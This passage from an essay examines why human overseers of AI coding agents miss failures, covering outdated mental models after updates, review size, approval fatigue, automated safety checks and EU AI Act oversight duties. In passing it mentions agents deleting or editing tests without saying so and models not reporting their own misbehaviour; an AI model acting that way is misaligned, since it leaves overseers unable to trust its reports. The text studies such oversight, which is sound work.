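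Experts in other fields have had similar trouble. Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, describes an experiment in which changing the rules of bridge generally hurt expert players more than novices. In another, expert accountants were worse than novices at using a new tax law that replaced an earlier rule on deductions. *Expertise as mental set* adds that the accountants had only just read about the new law, so having the correct information wasn't enough to displace the old habit.

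The accountants are better evidence than the bridge players that an old schema can be worse than none. The bridge experts started out better than the novices, so they had more room to get worse, and they may still have played better after the rules changed. Kilov also urges caution, because expert bridge players don't need to be good at handling arbitrary rule changes. An overseer does need to cope with updates, but these aren't arbitrary, and much of what the overseer knows will probably still apply after them.

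Greater expertise may also help. *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* (2007) gave chess players problems that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution prevented even experts from finding the better one, but it affected stronger players less. Perhaps an expert on a model would quickly notice that it had changed, but few overseers will have years to study one model, as chess masters have with a game whose rules stay the same.

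Outdated knowledge can cause accidents when people work with machines. Besnard argues in *Interface changes causing accidents. An empirical study of negative transfer* that experts inevitably carry their old ways of working over to a new device, because this saves mental effort and is usually good enough. When the old habit does harm, it is called negative transfer.

*From Use to Oversight* (2026) cites research in which inaccurate mental models led to unwarranted scepticism as well as over-reliance. An overseer who remembers that an agent used to handle time zones badly may keep checking every change that involves them long after an update has fixed the problem. This wastes time, but it's much safer than trusting the search for the word "test".

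### Twenty beliefs and four updates

A simple calculation gives a feel for how quickly knowledge of a model could go out of date. Suppose an overseer knows 20 regularities in an agent's behaviour, all of them true at first, and each update makes a random 15% of those still true false. If the overseer learns nothing new, then after four updates:

regularities still true = 20 × 0.85⁴ ≈ 10

Now suppose the overseer finds and corrects half of the false beliefs before the next update. The table shows how many of the 20 beliefs are true on average.

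| Update | No relearning | With relearning, just after the update | With relearning, before the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17.0 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Second | 14.5 | 15.7 | 17.9 |
| Third | 12.3 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Fourth | 10.4 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| After many | 0 | 14.8 | 17.4 |

With relearning, accuracy settles into a cycle. If *a* is the share of beliefs that are true just before an update, the update leaves 0.85*a* true, and the overseer then corrects half of the rest:

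a = 0.85a + ½(1 − 0.85a), so a = 0.5 / 0.575 ≈ 0.87

The overseer is therefore right about 87% of the regularities before each update and 74% just after it, no matter how long they have done the job.

An overseer who is right about three-quarters of an agent's habits will often be wrong about at least one of the several beliefs that a diagnosis usually combines. If a diagnosis depends on three beliefs, and each has an independent 74% chance of being true, all three will be true only about 40% of the time. Just before an update, the chance that all three are true is about 66%. A diagnosis with many interacting elements is harder to hold in mind and more likely to contain a false belief.

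The most important omission from this sum is that the overseer doesn't know which beliefs are false. To find half of the false ones without any clues, the overseer would have to check about ten of the 20 beliefs, and about seven of those ten would be true. If each check takes 35 runs, as it might for behaviour as rare as the unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise, ten checks would take 350. A surprise would show the overseer where to look, but some surprises are failures that the overseer was supposed to prevent.

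The overseer could also respond by doubting everything. That would avoid false confidence but give up the advantage of a schema, because the overseer would have to consider each belief separately again.

The 15% figure is invented, and real updates won't falsify the overseer's beliefs at random. One change in training may alter several related habits and leave the rest alone. Some beliefs also matter far more than others, and an occasional update may make a false belief true again. The calculation also ignores new habits that an update introduces, which the overseer hasn't learned yet. On the other hand, a more reliable model may have fewer odd habits worth knowing about.

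### A better model and a worse team

An update can make a model more accurate and still result in more mistakes reaching customers. Suppose an agent writes 100 repairs, 50 to database code and 50 to code that handles time zones. The database repairs are all correct, but 20 of the time-zone repairs are wrong. A developer who has learned this pattern checks only the time-zone repairs and catches all 20 mistakes. The provider then updates the model, which makes only ten mistakes in 100 similar repairs, six with databases and four with time zones. The developer still checks only the time-zone repairs, so the six database mistakes reach customers.

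Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea of an update's compatibility with users' earlier experience to describe this problem. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed an additional penalty during training for new errors, meaning cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In outline:

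training penalty = ordinary errors + λ × new errors

A higher λ makes the new version more likely to keep what the old one got right, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate overall. In the example, a high λ would have made the six new database mistakes less likely, perhaps with a few more time zone mistakes, which the developer was still checking for.

A provider updating a system can't easily preserve what every user has learned about it, because users learn different things. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) tailored updates to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

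Both papers predate coding agents, and their models chose from a fixed set of answers, so new errors were easy to identify. A coding agent can fix the same bug correctly in many ways. It can also stop mentioning the tests it edits without making more mistakes. A penalty on new errors wouldn't discourage that change, even though the overseer relied on the agent mentioning those edits.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system even after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that simply telling people about an update can help repair their trust after a failure. That may be good for the provider, but users who trust the system again may still have wrong expectations of it.

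People sometimes start exploring again when they switch models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. It covered how people phrased their requests, such as whether they wrote "please" or "help me", but not what the requests were about. Most users settled into habits within three to five sessions. The study also examined 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their last few sessions with GPT-3.5 were worded almost identically, but their first few with GPT-4 differed from these about as much as a beginner's early sessions differ from one another.

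This is some evidence that people explore again when they can see that something has changed. But the 246 people had chosen to switch and knew the model was new, so the result may not apply to people whose provider updates a model without changing its name. The comparison between the two models also covers a longer period than the comparison within GPT-3.5, so some of the difference may be ordinary drift. And people can try new phrases without finding out what the new model does.

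Zhu and colleagues also mention the release of GPT-5, when OpenAI abruptly withdrew GPT-4o and users complained that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new models, similarly found that people experience a release as a change to a familiar system. It recommends keeping established models available during the transition where possible.

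Using two versions side by side could also cause problems. In *Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces*, Raissi, Dimara and colleagues had people alternate between two keyboard layouts. Learning the second layout made people significantly worse at using the whole of the first, even when the two differed only slightly. A developer who switches between two similar agents might likewise confuse how they behave, although an agent's behavior is not much like a keyboard layout.

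### Situation awareness

Psychologists have a separate theory for people who must keep up with a changing situation, such as pilots and control-room operators. It is called situation awareness, and the engineer Mica Endsley did much to develop it. It has three levels. People have to notice the relevant facts, understand what they mean together, and anticipate what will happen next. A developer watching the agent at the online shop might notice that it has edited the cache, understand that the program now saves the full price, and anticipate that prices saved earlier will still be wrong until somebody clears them.

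Cognitive load theory is mainly about how much a person can hold in mind at once, while situation awareness is about whether what they have in mind matches what is happening now. A person can have a low load and still have poor situation awareness, like the overseer who searches for the word "test".

Research on automation suggests that having less to do can reduce situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on specialists' knowledge. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem: people who leave work to an automated system are poorly prepared to take over from it. The problem depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Lost skills, complacency and reduced feedback could all contribute, but Endsley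 and Kiris thought the most likely reason for the lower awareness was that people had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

This conflicts with a simple reading of cognitive load theory, under which an expert system that takes over part of the navigation should free some working memory, much as a worked example does for a student. But what a student learns from a worked example stays true, while a navigator needs to know the ship's current position, which keeps changing.

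Software developers may be moving in the same direction as the navigators. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a longitudinal study of professional developers in which 82% said they were spending less time writing code, and their work was shifting towards checking it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* cites studies in which people who used agents focused more on monitoring and debugging what the agents did. Debugging can be very active work, so these developers aren't necessarily out of the loop. They still process information actively when they investigate an agent's diagnosis, but not when they just read the summary and click "accept".

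*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* connects its account of the runaway agent with the out-of-the-loop problem, and argues that the new cause is that code has become very easy to produce. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a possible remedy, since they keep the operator involved in a changing task.

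Situation awareness describes a debugging session with an agent better than cognitive load theory does, but it doesn't remove the problem of outdated knowledge. A developer needs a mental model of the agent to anticipate what it will do next, and that model may predate the agent's last update. The developer can follow every edit as it happens and still wrongly expect the agent to leave the tests alone. In the navigation experiment, the expert system failed in a way that people had to respond to, whereas an updated agent may work smoothly and give nobody a reason to reconsider their mental model.

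### Change as extra elements

Supporters of cognitive load theory can reasonably reply that change simply adds elements. If the agent swaps the order of calls halfway through the afternoon, the developer has to relate the old order, the new order and the time of the swap, because a customer's total depends on when they checked out. The double discount then has eight elements instead of six. The theory doesn't require elements to stay fixed, although most of its experiments have kept them fixed.

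The reply also fits the theory's account of intrinsic load, because a model update introduces new behaviour and makes an expert partly a novice again. Sweller and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be part of intrinsic load when the job involves dealing with it, as when doctors must decide quickly with incomplete information about a patient. An overseer who can't be sure what an update has changed faces similar uncertainty.

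This keeps much of the theory intact. It explains why working with an agent could become more demanding after an announced update, even for somebody who knew the previous version well. It implies that the overseer should then get more guidance again, although the theory's advice for long courses is only ever to reduce it. It also predicts that five related changes in one update will be harder to absorb than the same five spread over several, because the overseer has to understand how they interact.

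But the reply works only for changes that people know about. The overseer who searches for the word "test" doesn't know that the agent has changed, so they aren't processing any extra elements. They are holding a single false element, which doesn't overload them. A supporter could count the elements that the overseer ought to be considering, but that total would measure the load on somebody who knows about the update, not on this overseer.

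De Jong's complaint about unfalsifiable explanations applies here too, so researchers would need to count the changes before seeing how people cope with them. For example, they could give experienced overseers an updated agent and tell only half of them what had changed. If change adds elements only for those who know about it, the informed group should have a higher load and catch more of the agent's mistakes. In most experiments on cognitive load, researchers expect the group with the lower load to do better, so anyone who judged these overseers by their load would prefer the uninformed group, even though it would miss more mistakes.

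## What follows for the way human oversight is arranged

People can miss failures even when their load is light, so an organisation should judge its oversight by how many failures people catch and how much time and effort that takes. Several measures might help, and most would be worth trying even if cognitive load theory can't explain why people tire.

### Smaller changes per review

If an agent changes less at once, a reviewer should have fewer interacting elements to keep in mind, and so miss fewer faults. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested this in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019) with 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers. Each reviewed one small and two large changes to an open-source program, to which the researchers had added faults. Reviewers found 59% of the faults in the small change and 35% in the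 large ones. Some faults are easier to spot than others, so the researchers also compared a single type, in which the code passes two values in the wrong order. Reviewers caught this type 76% of the time in the small change, but caught one example in the first large change only 36% of the time.

Most participants also took a working-memory test. Those with higher scores found somewhat more of the faults that involve several parts of the code (a rank correlation of 0.24), but no more of the others (−0.01). This fits cognitive load theory, because only the first kind requires people to relate many elements. The theory also implies that larger changes should have hurt people with low scores most, but there was no clear sign of this. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the large changes overloaded reviewers or reviewers put too little effort into them.

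The signs of fatigue were mixed. Reviewers spent about 30% less time on the second large change than on the first and found fewer faults, but they did about as well on the wrong-order faults. The hours they had worked before the experiment were almost unrelated to how many faults they found.

Very small changes can cause problems too. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests, proposed changes that other developers review before adding them to a project. Each additional file reduced the odds of a reviewer commenting on any one file by 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce them by about 60%. But latent bugs, which developers fixed by changing the files later, were least common in pull requests with about ten files. The rate was 35%, compared with over 60% for two or three files and 59% for more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small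 change may leave out context the reviewer needs. Alternatively, developers may make many small changes to code that was already troublesome.

Splitting a change between reviewers can hide a fault like the double discount. If one reviewer sees the discount rule and another sees the cache, both may approve, because the fault lies in how the two interact. But the edit to the delivery form is unrelated and belongs in a separate review, so it's better to divide an agent's work by purpose than by number of lines.

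The usual guidance is given in lines of code. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's advice that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 usually too large, and a developer who said that beyond 50 lines "my brain doesn't have the capacity to do a good code review". *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites advice not to review more than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, reviewing 1,000 lines would take five hours, and an agent can write them in minutes. Splitting them into ten reviews adds interruptions without reducing the reading, so an organisation that follows this advice may have to accept less code from its agents. The case for smaller changes doesn't depend on a theory of fatigue, because Baum's reviewers did worse on large changes within an hour and a half.

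### Records of ideas and actions

An overseer investigating the deleted test had four possible causes and two facts to keep in mind. A shared record could list each suspected cause, how to check it, the expected result and the actual result, so the overseer could concentrate on one cause at a time. It would also show which causes nobody had checked. Starr and Storey cite research by Vessey in which developers sometimes named a possible cause but never checked it.

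The closest evidence is a University of Zurich study, reported in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, in which checklists made the search for faults in code more efficient. It supports keeping a record only indirectly, because a checklist sets out what reviewers should look for, whereas a record preserves what they have found. Keeping a record takes a few minutes for each test. An agent could draft it, but somebody would then have to check the draft. Each entry also needs the date and the model's version, because an update can make an old result misleading.

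Overseers also need an automatic log of the commands the agent ran, the files it changed, the instructions it had at the time, and the number of tests before and after. The agent's own summary can't replace this log, because models don't always report their own misbehaviour. If the log shows that the number of tests fell from 212 to 211, even a newcomer can see that a test was deleted. Starr and Storey describe a study by Perscheid and colleagues of developers at work. One developer began with the most recently changed code, and another read the logs to see which parts of the system were involved. This is evidence that developers use logs, but not that better logs lead to better diagnoses.

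A complete log of a three-hour run would be too long to read, so it should be searchable and list unusual events first. The reason to write down ideas is that working memory is limited, and it doesn't depend on depletion. The reason to keep logs hardly depends on either, because even a well-rested person can't recall information that nobody recorded.

### How many agents to supervise at once

With each additional agent, the developer has another task, diagnosis and set of edits to recall whenever that agent returns. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four agent sessions. The engineer checks on them when needed, but reviews each action when the work affects other teams. One person's habit doesn't show that four is safe. The BCG survey's results for people with four or more AI tools don't establish a limit either, because a person can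 run ten agents with one tool. Rogelberg quotes Julie Bedard, who co-authored the survey, as saying that people felt there were "too many decisions to make".

Time imposes a limit even if working memory doesn't. Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes and its result takes eight minutes to check:

most agents one person can keep up with = (20 + 8) / 8 = 3.5

With four agents, some results will have to wait or get less than eight minutes. If faster agents finish in ten minutes, the limit falls to 2.25. Switching between tasks also takes time, so the real limit is probably lower. An organisation can measure these times itself and set a limit without settling why people get tired. The limit will leave some agents idle, which managers may find hard to accept when the agents are cheap.

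### Breaks and handovers

*Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes, with 2,335 participants in 22 samples. Breaks made people feel more vigorous (d = 0.36) and less tired (d = 0.35). The average effect on performance was smaller and could have been due to chance (d = 0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.37).

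The effect on performance also depended on the work people had been doing. It was positive after creative tasks (0.38) and clerical ones (0.56), though the clerical figure comes from only two studies. After cognitive tasks, such as memory tests and mental arithmetic, it was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Debugging is probably most like the cognitive tasks.

Even the improvement in how people feel may not apply to debugging. Eight of the nine studies of fatigue involved clerical work or emotionally demanding jobs such as nursing, and the two studies that measured vigour after cognitive tasks found almost no benefit (0.07). People also rated their own feelings and generally knew what kind of break they had been given, which could exaggerate the benefit. But the comparison group often had some kind of break too, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

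Albulescu and colleagues found that longer breaks improved performance more, and suggest that people may need over ten minutes to recover from highly demanding work. This is plausible, but the shortest breaks, of eight to ten seconds, were all tested in memory experiments. The type of task may therefore explain part of the apparent benefit of longer breaks.

Research on longer working periods is also mostly about how people feel. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a randomised trial in which surgeons who took several short breaks during a three-hour operation felt less tired afterwards. In another study, driving examiners who took breaks between tests felt less distressed and more vigorous at the end of an eight-hour day.

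Breaks take little time, and feeling better is a good enough reason to take them. But an organisation shouldn't assume that a five-minute break will help an overseer find more faults. Even if breaks clearly helped, that wouldn't show that cognitive load theory is right, because rival explanations of fatigue are also consistent with rest helping.

Handing the work to someone else brings in a rested overseer at once, but usually one who knows less about the problem. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which the share of reviewers without expertise in a part of a program was strongly related to the number of defects found there after release. In another study it cites, reviewers made more useful comments as they gained experience over their first year. A tired developer who knows the checkout may still understand the double discount better than a rested newcomer, though neither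 study made that comparison. A handover should do less harm after a diagnosis is finished than in the middle of one. The record of causes and tests would also help, as would half an hour of working together.

### Notes on model updates

With each new version, a provider could publish a short list of changes in the model's behavior. For example, one entry might be that an agent no longer mentions edits to tests before making them. An overseer who reads this will know to compare the test files instead of searching the agent's explanation.

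Reading a note may not be enough to change a habit, as with the accountants and the new tax law. So overseers should also try the new version on a few practice tasks, including one where the old check fails. No experiment has yet shown that such notes improve oversight of coding agents, and the argument for them comes from research on outdated expertise, not fatigue.

Providers already publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the coding agent will set aside some broad permissions that users granted earlier. It also compares Claude Code with a rival tool from OpenAI, and a footnote adds that OpenAI released a new version the week before, which could change the results. Notes on behaviour can go out of date just as quickly, so they need version numbers. Providers would also have to test for changes in behaviour before each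 release, and they can warn only about changes they have looked for.

### Approval requests and AI that checks AI

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Despite the name, the cause may be habit rather than mental fatigue.

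According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these requests. This could be reasonable, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, possibly because a plan gives them more to think about than the latest of fifty routine commands.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with such a command, without letting it run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

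The decline fits the idea that approval becomes habitual, but fatigue or boredom could produce it too. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Since about 83% approved the dangerous command even early on, neither habit nor fatigue that builds up over a session can explain most of the failures. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with code they care about.

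Claude Code now uses an AI check by default on several plans to allow actions it judges safe and block risky ones. In the same experiment, the check caught 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length. Testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Requiring human approval as well as the check for every command would have raised the combined rate to only 89.6%.

These are a company's figures for its own product, and a check could score well by blocking too much. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the check doesn't slow legitimate work. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also tested the check with artificial attacks. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the check, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

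An AI tool that reviews code gives a person more to judge than one that blocks a command. Suppose a second model attributes the double discount to the cache, while the agent attributes it to duplicate accounts. The developer may have less code to read, but must compare two diagnoses and decide how far to trust each model. Anthropic's check avoids some of this work because, when it blocks a command, the agent usually has to look for another way to proceed. It goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

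This arrangement could leave people with fewer requests to review, each deserving more attention. It could also leave them watching for rare events, which people do badly, and less practised when something goes wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Automatic checks would be useful whether people miss dangerous commands through overload, fatigue or habit, so the case for them doesn't depend on cognitive load theory.

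### Testing the overseers

The number of comments reviewers leave is a poor measure of oversight. In Rahman and colleagues' data, files with latent bugs were slightly more likely than others to have received comments. An organisation can learn more by planting known faults in the work and recording how many its overseers catch.

The organisation should plant both simple and complex faults, and count the good changes that overseers reject. It must remove every planted fault before the code goes into use. Anthropic's method, which changed only the text of the request, is a safe way to test approvals. Planted faults should also be fairly rare, because people who expect a fault in every change will look harder than usual. One of Baum's participants remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad".

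To test whether detection declines during the day, the organisation could plant faults at random times and compare the first two hours of work with the last two. Staggered starting times would help separate the effect of hours worked from the time of day. Reliably telling a 60% detection rate from a 40% one would take about 95 planted faults in each period. Ten overseers, each given one fault per period every day, would need about two working weeks. Smaller differences would take much longer to establish.

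A measure of load that doesn't rely on self-report would help explain the results. White and colleagues recommend the vibration test as a cheap alternative to brain and eye measurements. An organisation could use it in a few sample sessions, since responding to vibrations all day would be distracting. The patterns below suggest where to look first, but none proves a cause.

| What the organisation finds | Likely problem | What to try first |
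|---|---|---|
| Overseers miss complex faults from the first hour and react slowly | Overload | Fewer agents, or changes that are easier to understand as a whole |
| Detection falls during the day and recovers by the next morning | Mental fatigue or boredom | Shorter shifts or a change of task |
| Overseers miss faults at any hour but react quickly | Habit, low effort or an outdated mental model | Fewer routine approvals, and practice with the current model |

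Overseers may see these measures as surveillance. Telling them in advance that some faults are planted, and reporting results for teams rather than individuals, should make the measures easier to accept. Both steps would also make the organisation more likely to respond to poor results by changing the work instead of blaming whoever was on duty.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of AI systems it calls high-risk, which can include systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that repairs an online shop would not normally be high-risk, though a developer might use an agent to debug a high-risk system.

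The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI output
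- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If these organisations control the system's automatic logs, they must also keep them for at least six months.

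These duties don't apply yet. Under the July 2026 amendment, published in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so organisations may have to decide whether a model update counts as a significant change. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

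Neither article mentions fatigue or working memory, so an organisation could try to comply by naming a trained employee and giving them a stop button. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. On a narrow reading, Article 14 concerns what the system allows a person to do, so an overseer being tired one afternoon would not breach it.

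It's hard to see how someone is "enabled" to monitor a system if they are responsible for more output than they could read in a working day. A deployer that assigns so much work also isn't obviously providing the necessary support, and neither is one that knows its overseers regularly become too tired to notice failures but doesn't change their hours. Naming an overseer under those conditions probably doesn't meet a requirement for effective oversight. Rest alone wouldn't be enough, because an alert person with an outdated mental model may not understand the system's current limits. An automatic check can't replace the overseer, even if it catches more failures, because the Act requires oversight by natural persons.

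Courts and regulators will have to decide how much of this the law requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. Results from tests with planted faults, broken down by fault type and by hour, would be much better evidence of effective oversight than the overseer's job title.
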